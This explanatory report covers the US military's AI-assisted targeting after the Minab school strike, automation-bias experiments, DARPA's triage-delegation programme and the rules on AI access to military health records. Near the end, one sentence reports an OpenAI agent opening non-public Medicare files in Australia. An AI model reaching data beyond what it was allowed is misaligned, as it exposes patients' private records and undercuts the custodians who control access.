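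As of early July, a third stage of the damage assessment had not begun. In this stage, analysts, normally from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that leaders had never ordered it, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had undermined President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

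A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a body with no connection to the agencies that had a role in the strike. This explanation has some merit, since the DIA oversees the database that contained the stale entry and would have been examining its own work. But the official also said that the findings needed further study because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. A full review of the old intelligence would have helped with that, and one of CNN's sources said that the review and the independent investigation could have run at the same time.

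The secrecy may also have done practical harm. CNN's sources said that Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the command was still bombing Iran and other planners could have learned from them. If staff elsewhere still believed that Maven would catch old data, they could not have learned otherwise from the inquiry.

Trump at first denied American responsibility. In June he said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school and cited an investigation. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

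### Congress's demands and the UN finding

House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March about Maven's role. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Stewart and Ali (2026) report that month's public demand for the findings in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers complained in another letter on 8 October of an "apparent lack of action and accountability". A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

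Members of Congress have also had trouble examining the war in person. 72news.ru, a Russian news site relaying The Atlantic, reports that a memo of 3 March cut off Pentagon support for congressional visits to Central Command's area unless Hegseth personally approved them. The Pentagon refused a request from Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to see the command's base in Qatar, and one from Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases.

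The 2027 defence bill could force the Pentagon to hand over the report. A clause introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs in the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. But the deadline starts only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon has for months described a nearly finished investigation as ongoing. The clause also would not require the Pentagon to publish the report. The Senate draft seeks to compel the release of this report and other civilian-harm investigations.

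The most detailed official finding comes from outside the United States. In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command had denied carrying out. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters. That accusation makes it difficult to dismiss the mission as Tehran's ally.

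The mission found that American forces had recklessly directed the strike at the school building while aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It did not claim that anyone had meant to kill children. Old data alone would not support a finding of recklessness, because the people using it might not have known of the risk. The bypassed warnings that CNN describes would help to support it, though a prosecutor would still need to show what a particular commander understood. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Its *Iran* (2026) quotes the organization's Washington director, Sarah Yager, saying that the case could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

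The White House and the State Department rejected the UN finding, which is not binding. A later section explains how the law assigns liability to individuals and to states.

By 22 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike and almost three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not officially explained why the missiles hit the school. The families of the dead did not have the name of the officer who approved the attack, and there was no public sign that the Pentagon had disciplined anyone. After the Kunduz strike, the military released a redacted report within seven months and announced that it had disciplined 16 people.

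## Experiments on whether people catch wrong recommendations

Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected the Maven software to warn them about old data. Without a warning, an approver can stop a mistaken strike only by noticing the error. Researchers have tested how often people notice a machine's errors, mostly with students and members of the public, and more recently with some military participants.

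Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a label marking a clinic as a weapons store. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, as Bloomberg's sources said happened at Minab. People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the automated tracking of Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to the accidents. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified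 an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

### Identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The two sides' aircraft differed in the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds per picture and some features hidden. After the participant answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants got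 no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI. Using a model, the researchers estimated a rate of 20 per cent for people with the least background, rising to 25 per cent and then falling to 16 per cent for those with the most. On this evidence, people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot.

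These differences are modest, and they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure willingness to follow AI rather than the ability to catch its errors. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants aged 25 or under who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed the AI in 8.3 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for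 the other group.

The cadets did better, but military training may not be the reason. The comparison group took the test in 2022, when AI tools were less familiar, and came from nine countries. Its members got 52 per cent of their practice rounds right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. The cadets also earned a small course bonus for taking part, so they may have tried harder. Samotin also works at West Point. The paper, a preprint, attributes the cadets' better results to the academy's training but acknowledges that it cannot prove this.

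Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of the AI rounds they analysed. This figure looks too high because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although they describe excluding these rounds. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it did not reject the advice. With five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 AI rounds before any exclusions, close to the 516 they analysed.

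If so, the same counting also makes automation bias look smaller, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. If 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11 per cent of their right answers. The same calculation for the comparison group gives about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough, but they suggest the cadets' advantage was larger than published.

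### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined how people responded to random advice from a robot. Participants saw eight grey images for less than a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answers, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction had included a warning that it could be wrong.

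The first experiment had 135 participants, who reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. The second had 423 participants online, who reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of such cases. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to these decisions, and humanlike conversation had only a small effect.

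The robot's agreement also misled people. Participants who kept their answers after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer may likewise become more confident when an analyst and a targeting system agree.

The task was harder than most real reviews. The returning image gave no clue to the right answer, so participants had only their memory, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100, and an unsure person can sensibly defer to a machine that seems more capable. Holbrook and colleagues therefore show that people trust a machine without evidence that it is reliable, but not that they would ignore clear evidence against its advice. The cadets in the easier aircraft rounds had such evidence, which probably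 explains much of the difference between the two studies.

A field study from November 2025, *Robots in the moral loop*, seems to suggest the opposite. Participants considered ethical military decisions with advice from a robot or a person. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following it blindly, but people rarely describe their own behaviour that way, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did.

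The two results may also differ because the experiments asked different kinds of questions. People may distrust a machine's moral judgment and still trust it to identify what is in a picture. For targeting, trust in the machine's identification is more dangerous, because almost any commander would reject advice to bomb a school but might accept a label identifying the school as a naval facility.

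### Fewer options and less sense of responsibility

Targeting software may present an officer with a single proposal to accept or refuse. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limiting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, an AI system left six, four, two or one of six actions available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The correct action was available in every situation except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

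Participants with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less morally responsible for the crash. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. A designer could therefore remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as they still had a real choice.

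It is less clear whether the participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract of *Don't blame me* states that their judgments about the AI did not differ between groups, but the paper's results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. Faas and colleagues regard this option as a pseudo-choice because rejecting everything could not save the drone. An officer who refuses a proposed target, by contrast, does prevent the attack. But an officer who feels that they are only there to confirm may look less hard for a reason to refuse, though the experiment measured only feelings and did not test this. Officers have the same legal responsibility even if the screen offers only one button.

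### DARPA's battlefield triage programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms for triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first, when experts do not agree on a right answer (DARPA, 2022). Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its output with a known answer, but that does not work if two good medics would treat different casualties first. The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm's choices match a person's. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, calls the result an alignment score. Evaluators then examine whether a higher score makes people more willing to delegate decisions to the algorithm.

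*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes the kind of scenario involved. A language model reads about an emergency and chooses from several actions, each labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. It must pick the action that matches its assigned level. DARPA (2023) assigned the companies Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms and CACI to run the evaluation. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that its system uses a language model to score each option and a separate statistical model to make the final recommendation.

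The evaluation team reports its results in McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. It tested four attributes:

- how much weight a person gives to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation
- how far the person favours casualties from their own unit
- how much the person protects their own safety
- whether the person searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones

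The results cover 64 military medical personnel. Most were probably combat medics, since 52 of the 75 people recruited were. The participants first made their own triage decisions. The researchers then showed them the decisions of three AIs: one set to resemble them, one unadjusted and one set to differ from them. The participants rated their trust in each and had to choose which decision-maker they would delegate the decisions to.

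People who delegated chose the similar AI over the unadjusted one in 85 per cent of these choices. Both options were AI systems, so the figure does not show how often medics would hand decisions to an AI. Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

Kitware reports another figure of 85 per cent, which is DARPA's target for the share of human decisions delegated to AI in the second phase of its programme, up from 60 per cent in the first. The second phase deals with cybersecurity. The programme is meant to go beyond decision support. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that the goal of the second phase, which began in April 2025, is "human-off-the-loop delegation",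 in which the AI decides without a person's approval.

These results do not show whether medics catch bad recommendations. An AI that decides as the medic would may even be harder for the medic to check, because it repeats the medic's preferences. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who favours casualties from the same unit might trust an AI that does the same, even though such favouritism would break that rule. The researchers measured these preferences and did not recommend them. A high alignment score cannot show that a triage decision is lawful or medically sound.

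### A worked example of review time and missed errors

The rates in this example are assumptions, because armed forces publish almost no error rates for the systems they use. Error rates can vary greatly between models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulated conflict and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Those models are now old, and they simulated whole countries rather than targeting staff.

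Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors stop 30 and let 20 through. If they reject no correct recommendations, about 2 per cent of the approved recommendations are wrong, down from 5 per cent without review.

Real reviewers would also reject some good recommendations. If they rejected one in ten of the 950 good ones, they would turn down 95 of those along with the 30 bad ones. About three in four rejections would be mistakes, and a commander who saw only the delays might tell them to reject fewer.

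One person reviewing all 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, without sleep or breaks, would have 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers dividing the work would have about 14 minutes per recommendation, or seven if they worked 12-hour shifts. This volume is a realistic concern, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

But extra time helps only with errors the reviewer can see. Suppose 15 of the 50 errors come from outdated entries in a database that both the AI and the reviewer use. The record still lists a building as a naval facility, the AI repeats this, and the reviewer finds that the recommendation matches the record. The other 35 errors are visible in the file, such as a wrong label on a clear picture of a truck. The reviewer who caught 30 errors found them all in this second group, so even with unlimited time that reviewer could find at most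 five more.

| Assumed arrangement | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| One reviewer using the same record as the AI | 20 |
| The same reviewer with unlimited time | At least 15 |
| Two reviewers using that record | About 16 |
| One reviewer and a new source that exposes 80 per cent of the outdated entries | 8 |

A second reviewer who uses the same record finds most of the five visible errors that the first one missed, but none of the 15 hidden ones. At least 15 of the 20 missed errors therefore remain, rather than the eight expected if the second reviewer, like the first, caught 60 per cent of the errors.

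### Testing the proposed remedies

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive training. Cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for being a cadet. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that very short courses could be risky, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. This is only a warning, because their study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

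Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a system improves, its users may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. Training may need to include mistakes by a system that is usually right.

**Explanations.** Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also doesn't help people catch an outdated record if it draws on that same record. The explanation "The database lists this site as a naval facility" would have been true, but it would not have exposed the fatal mistake.

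**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But participants in their study gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first leaves a useful record of what the reviewer thought, but it does not give an unsure reviewer any new evidence.

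None of these experiments tests the effect of adding a second reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving overseers different tasks instead of having them all repeat the same check. One person would review individual outputs, another would look for patterns across many, and a third would check compliance with the rules. Someone who saw a month of corrections might notice that many errors came from one old database, which would be hard to spot from a single target. The framework is based on expert discussion and still needs testing.

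Checking against **independent data** is the remedy with the best support, though much of that support is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which independent checking ranks among the most effective ways to reduce automation bias. Their cadets, who could check the AI's advice against a picture, did far better than Holbrook's participants, who could not. For a building, the check might be a recent satellite image, read by an analyst who has not seen the AI's label. New images take time and scarce sensors, so a command that cannot check every target should start with old entries and buildings near homes, schools or hospitals.

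### From the laboratory to a command post

A command post has safeguards that these experiments lacked. Analysts know their subject, lawyers advise them, several people see the same file, and a decision may take hours instead of seconds. Participants in the drone and missile simulations also knew that nobody would die, so real staff might take more care.

Other differences could make real reviewers worse at catching errors. They may be tired, under fire or reluctant to contradict a senior officer, and they may have approved hundreds of similar targets that day. About half of the advice in the aircraft and missile experiments was wrong, whereas a targeting system that is right 95 per cent of the time gives its users far less reason to stay vigilant. Kahn and colleagues also tested only errors of commission, so their results do not show how often an officer would notice a problem if the software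 gave no alert.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a person supervise a machine creates a "false sense of security". Sometimes human involvement makes things worse. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. But the computer's task is narrow, and everyone on deck can see at once whether it worked, whereas a command that bombs the wrong building may not find out for months and may never check.

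Kahn also argues that armed forces are well placed to manage the problem because they control how their staff train and which procedures they follow. The percentages from these experiments cannot serve as the catch rate of a real targeting team, but a command could measure its own rate by planting known errors, including outdated records, in an exercise and counting how many its staff catch. It could then repeat the exercise with more time, a second reviewer or fresh images to see which change reduces the number of missed errors.

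## Who may let a military AI use health records and hospital systems

A new source of data can expose errors that a second reviewer of the same record would miss, but it often belongs to someone else. Medical data is among the hardest to obtain. Patient files could help a commander judge whether a soldier is fit to deploy, or whether armed men at a hospital's side entrance are guarding a headquarters or visiting wounded friends. Who decides whether software may read those files depends on whose they are and what the software is for.

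American rules govern three of the four requests in the table. The request for a foreign hospital's network falls mainly under the law of armed conflict.

| Request | Data custodian | Legal ground | Approver | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A readiness tool asks for a US service member's record | The clinic or hospital that holds it | The military command exception | The provider, for a purpose the command considers necessary | Not needed, though the rules for mental-health care are stricter |
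| A casualty-routing system asks civilian hospitals for beds and patient data | Each hospital for its own data, and the military for its casualties' records | The hospital's agreement with the government, and permission to share records for treatment | A military centre validates the transfer and the hospital accepts the patient | Not needed for treatment, but patients can opt out of the electronic exchange |
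| A developer wants military records to train a model | The military health system | Patient authorisation, a waiver, or removal of identities | An ethics or privacy board, if patients have not agreed | Needed unless a board waives it or the data no longer identifies anyone |
| An operation would enter a foreign hospital's network | The foreign hospital | The law of armed conflict and national orders | Whoever holds authority for the cyber operation | Nobody asks the hospital or its patients |

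### A readiness tool asks for a soldier's record

The privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 American health-insurance law, binds doctors, hospitals and health insurers. They generally need a patient's authorisation to disclose an identifiable record, except for listed purposes such as treatment. Under the military command exception, they may also disclose the records of armed forces personnel for "activities deemed necessary by appropriate military command authorities" to carry out the military mission, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

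The exception applies only if the military has first published who counts as a command authority and for which purposes it may use the records. The Department of Defense did this in its notice *DoD Health Information Privacy Program* (April 2003). The Coast Guard, which belongs to another department, published its own notice in the Federal Register (2003) later that month. According to the Military Health System's *Military Command Exception*, the purposes include deciding whether someone is fit for duty or for a particular assignment, and other activities necessary for the mission.

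*Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine* (Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes MERIT, a program that already analyses military health data to predict who will enter the disability evaluation system within six months. The paper also describes wearable sensors that help commanders assess their troops' health by recording vital signs, location and movement. If a unit issues the sensors and keeps the readings itself, doctors and insurers may never hold the data, in which case HIPAA would not apply.

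The published purposes easily cover a request to check one soldier's fitness for a parachute course, but a tool that continuously reads every file in a brigade is harder to justify. *The Military Command Exception and Disclosing PHI of Armed Forces Personnel*, published on the website of Tripler Army Medical Center in Hawaii, tells providers to disclose only the minimum necessary and explains that the exception does not give commanders direct access to the electronic record. A dashboard that let a commander click through from a readiness score to the underlying notes would therefore conflict with that guidance. A better design would keep the analysis inside the medical system and send commanders only what they need, such as "no heavy lifting until 1 March".

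HIPAA allows the provider to refuse. Tripler Army Medical Center's *The Military Command Exception Frequently Asked Questions* confirms this for ordinary medical records and advises providers to keep a roster of approved commanders. But the Department of Defense's *DoDI 6025.18* (2019) requires military clinics to make health information available to the appropriate command authorities under the department's procedures, so a military doctor has less room to refuse than a civilian one.

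Getz argues in *Closing the Gap in Access to Military Health Care Records* that civilian providers should also have to give commanders health records. Reservists often see civilian doctors, so their commanders may not learn of a serious condition. A readiness tool could likewise rate a sick reservist as healthy because it has no record of the illness. Requiring disclosure would fill that gap, but some reservists might then avoid their doctors, and the tool would again lack data.

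Once a commander has the information, HIPAA no longer protects it. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs personal records held by federal agencies, still does, and it restricts access to officials who need the information for their work. The command exception covers only armed forces personnel, so it would not give a readiness tool the records of a soldier's spouse. A separate HIPAA clause allows but does not require providers to disclose anyone's records, including a civilian's, to authorised federal officials for lawful intelligence and national-security activities.

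### Mental-health records

The Department of Defense's *Command Notification Requirements to Dispel Stigmas in Providing Mental Health Care* (2023) bars providers from telling a commander that a service member has voluntarily sought mental-health care or education about substance misuse, unless the member agrees or one of nine circumstances applies. If one of those circumstances applies, the provider must notify the commander but disclose only the minimum information.

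The circumstances include a serious risk of harm to the member, to other people or to a specific mission. They also include admission to or discharge from inpatient care, an acute condition that impairs the member's work, treatment for a substance misuse disorder, an evaluation that a commander has ordered, and sensitive posts such as those involving nuclear weapons. The ninth circumstance covers any other case in which the mission outweighs confidentiality. A medical official or hospital commander at the rank of colonel, navy captain or civilian equivalent, or above, must decide each such case individually.

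These rules require judgments that a readiness tool cannot make. To report a risk to the mission, the provider must know the patient's duties and conclude that a symptom affects them. A model's score might prompt a provider to look again at a patient, but the provider still has to reach that conclusion.

The score can also reveal what the rule protects. Suppose a tool reads therapy notes and lowers a sergeant's readiness from 90 to 60. The commander sees only the number, but knows that the sergeant has no injury and has been leaving work early on Tuesdays, and could easily guess that the sergeant is in therapy. Leaving therapy notes out of the score, unless a provider has found that one of the nine circumstances applies, would prevent this. The tool would then miss some people who are unfit, but the Pentagon has already accepted that human commanders will miss some too, so that troops will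 seek help.

A model that predicts suicide risk can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few people are at risk. Rakhilin and colleagues describe a model that used social media posts by service members and veterans to find people at risk of suicide. It identified 85 per cent of those at risk and correctly cleared 96 per cent of the others, and 64 per cent of the people it flagged were at risk. That last figure depends on how common the risk is in the group. Among 10,000 troops of whom 100 were at risk, the same model would flag 85 of them and 396 others, so only about 18 per cent of the people it flagged would be at risk.

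Nearly 400 people could lose assignments over a condition they do not have if those flags go to commanders, whereas most mistakes sent to a clinician would lead only to a phone call. The Department of Veterans Affairs sends its flags to people who can offer care. Its REACH-VET program identifies the 0.1 per cent of patients at highest risk, about 6,700 veterans a month, for its own coordinators to contact. Public posts also fall outside HIPAA because no doctor or insurer holds them, so a commander could use such a model to learn things that a therapist would have had to keep secret.

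The Brandon Act, a 2021 law, lets service members ask a superior for a mental-health evaluation. The NLG Military Law Task Force's *The Brandon Act increases access to mental health evaluations* quotes the limits on what the command may then learn. The provider can confirm that the evaluation took place, disclose what a 2023 instruction allows, and share anything else the member has authorised. A referral in the command's files does not permit software to collect the results.

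### Routing casualties to civilian hospitals

The National Disaster Medical System is a partnership between four federal departments and civilian hospitals that volunteer to take patients. It serves disaster victims, and it would also take military casualties if a war produced more than military and veterans' hospitals could treat. Suppose that during such a war, an AI system proposes sending 30 burned and wounded soldiers to a hospital in Ohio.

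The proposal alone cannot move a patient. A treating clinician must request each transfer. A patient-movement centre under US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, then validates the request, and a flight surgeon there checks that the patient can safely fly. A federal coordinating centre near the destination, run by the Pentagon or the Department of Veterans Affairs, collects reports of free beds and arranges the reception. The civilian hospital must also accept the patients. Software could rank destinations throughout this process without replacing any of these approvals.

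By joining, the hospital agrees to report its available beds and to take patients when it has room. It does not give the military general access to its patient files or control over its admissions. HIPAA does not restrict bed counts because they don't identify anyone. The counts can still be misleading, however. If the hospital reports 12 free beds in its burn unit but has nurses for only four, the system could send eight patients to beds without nurses. Someone at the hospital needs to be able to correct the number before the aircraft leaves.

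The casualties' records raise few legal problems. HIPAA lets providers share records for treatment without the patient's authorisation, and treatment includes coordinating care and referring a patient to another hospital. HIPAA's rule against sharing more than the minimum necessary does not apply when one provider asks another for records to treat someone. But the Ohio hospital's existing patients are not part of the transfer. If the routing system needs their files to predict how many will go home by Friday, the hospital could make the forecast itself and send only the number.

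Military and veterans' hospitals share records with civilian providers through a joint electronic exchange, which includes patients automatically unless they opt out. Opting out stops sharing through the exchange, but the military doctor can still send notes with the patient, because the permission to share for treatment does not depend on the exchange. When a patient has opted out, the routing software should show the missing record as missing, because treating the blank as a sign that a soldier has no allergies could cause a medical error.

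Patients may need to consent to the use of AI separately from the sharing of their records. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) summarises Rose and Shapiro's framework for civilian hospitals. Under this framework, patients should give full informed consent to autonomous or diagnostic systems that significantly change standard care, but need only be told about tools that support a clinician's decision. The choice between seeking consent and telling the patient depends on the system's autonomy, how far it departs from normal practice, how much it interacts with the patient, the clinical risk and the administrative burden.

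On that test, a system that only suggests a hospital would need no more than a notice, but a system that could send patients without a clinician's approval would need more. Many casualties would be unconscious and unable to consent, and Bignami and colleagues report the view that existing legal exceptions for emergency care should then apply. Those exceptions allow a doctor to save a life without waiting for a signature, but they are a weaker justification for removing the doctor from the decision. The inability of casualties to consent is therefore a good reason to keep the people who validate their transfers.

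### Training a model on military health records

A contractor wants 200,000 trauma records from military hospitals to train a model that predicts severe bleeding. The patients gave their information to get treatment, and most would gain nothing from the model. The contractor can ask each patient for authorisation, obtain a waiver from a board, or use records that no longer identify anyone.

Asking 200,000 people for permission is slow, so developers are likely to prefer a waiver. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 6025.18* (2019), the waiver comes from either an institutional review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, or a privacy board. A privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the researchers, and nobody with a conflict of interest may review the project.

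The board must find that the research poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and could not practicably be done without both the waiver and the records. It also needs a plan to protect the identifying details, a plan to destroy them as early as the research permits, and written assurances against reuse. These conditions suit a research team that analyses a file and then deletes it. They suit AI training less well, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The contractor could delete every file and still hold a model that contains a patient's details, or use that model to build another product. For the assurances to protect patients, the board should ask what will happen to the model as well as the records.

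Researchers may use records without a waiver in two narrower cases. They may look through records to plan a study, but may not remove any. For research on people who have died, they need only state that the study concerns the dead alone and needs the records, and prove the deaths if asked. A developer could therefore train a model on fatal casualties without a board's approval under this manual, but it would be a poor model of bleeding because its training data would include no patients who survived.

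HIPAA does not cover records once they are de-identified. To de-identify them, the custodian can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Military patients are easier to identify than most. If a record describes a female helicopter pilot who lost her left hand in a 2026 crash, a newspaper report may be enough to identify her. Review by an expert who knows how much the press has published about casualties would be safer than relying on a checklist of identifiers.

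Bignami and colleagues discuss technical alternatives. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the raw records never leave the hospital. Synthetic data imitates the statistics of real patients without copying any individual patient. Both methods reduce the chance of exposure, but they don't show that patients would have agreed to the purpose. Some soldiers who would willingly help train a bleeding detector might object to a model that decides who is fit to serve.

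How a project is described can also change who approves it. HIPAA lets a hospital use records to improve the quality of its own care without a patient's authorisation or a board's waiver. A military hospital adjusting its own bleeding alarm could reasonably rely on this, but a contractor building a product for other customers is not improving the hospital's own care. Officials who want to move quickly will be tempted to call both quality improvement.

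### The Pentagon's AI policy and its health data

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 presses all these custodians to release data. The Department of War (2026) authorised its chief digital and AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in statute. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), lists "aggressive data-access mandates" among the strategy's main elements. *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Soldier Systems, 2026) reports that the office was renamed in November.

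The strategy does not mention health records. It cannot override HIPAA or the Privacy Act, and the Pentagon cannot waive the health department's privacy regulations. The Pentagon's own manuals are easier to waive. The board could not waive the basic test for mental-health disclosures, because Congress wrote it into the defence act for 2023. But the requirement for a colonel-level approver in special cases comes from a Pentagon instruction, which the board might treat as a barrier. Even the highest security clearance does not establish a medical need to know.

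The seven-day rule gives a hospital's privacy officer a reason to approve requests even where the law has not changed, because the officer must now justify a refusal to Washington but not an approval. That incentive is reasonable for maintenance logs, but for patient files it would be safer to make the requester explain the need first.

In its data strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals and clinics, plans to name an owner and a steward for each critical area of data, create a single process for requests, track where data comes from, and build privacy protection into products from the start. Naming owners would tell developers whom to ask for data. The strategy does not discuss patient consent, so it leaves open whether an owner should refuse a lawful request because patients would not expect that use.

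A Digital Policy Council created in March 2025 helps review the tools themselves. By September 2025 it had identified more than 100 AI projects and started reviewing them, according to the Military Health System's *Harnessing the power of AI governance for warfighter readiness* (2025). Susan Orsega, who chairs the council, cited a cancer-care AI that often made unsafe or irrelevant recommendations, which she blamed on a lack of oversight and auditing. The council's aims include accountability for each tool and training for the clinicians who use it. But its public account also describes health data as a "readiness tool", which reflects the commander's interest in the data more than the patient's.

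The agency's data chief, Jesus Caban, described a similar mixture in a 2026 interview. *How the Defense Health Agency Is Building the Data Foundation* (2026) summarises his plans for shared governance across more than 100 systems, using the Pentagon's War Data Platform to share information securely. The uses include clinical notes, mental-health models and readiness prediction. Connecting the systems could spare patients from repeating their medical history at every base. It also makes it easier for a therapist's notes to reach a commander, and the agency would need separate permissions for each use to prevent that.

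Written permissions alone are not enough, so custodians must also enforce access limits technically. A civilian incident in Australia showed this in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files.

### Is consent under military command voluntary?

The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes software that records medical appointments and drafts the notes. The provider must obtain the patient's verbal consent before recording, can pause at any time, and must review and sign the note. This consent rule is the clearest in the agency's recent AI work. About 400 providers at four military hospitals and clinics had access to the software between 31 October and 11 December 2025, and the agency extended it worldwide in 2026.

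The programme's manager said patients liked having a doctor who looked at them instead of at a screen. The agency doesn't say how many patients refused the tool. If almost none did, the reason could be that the tool is helpful, or that soldiers are reluctant to refuse a doctor who outranks them.

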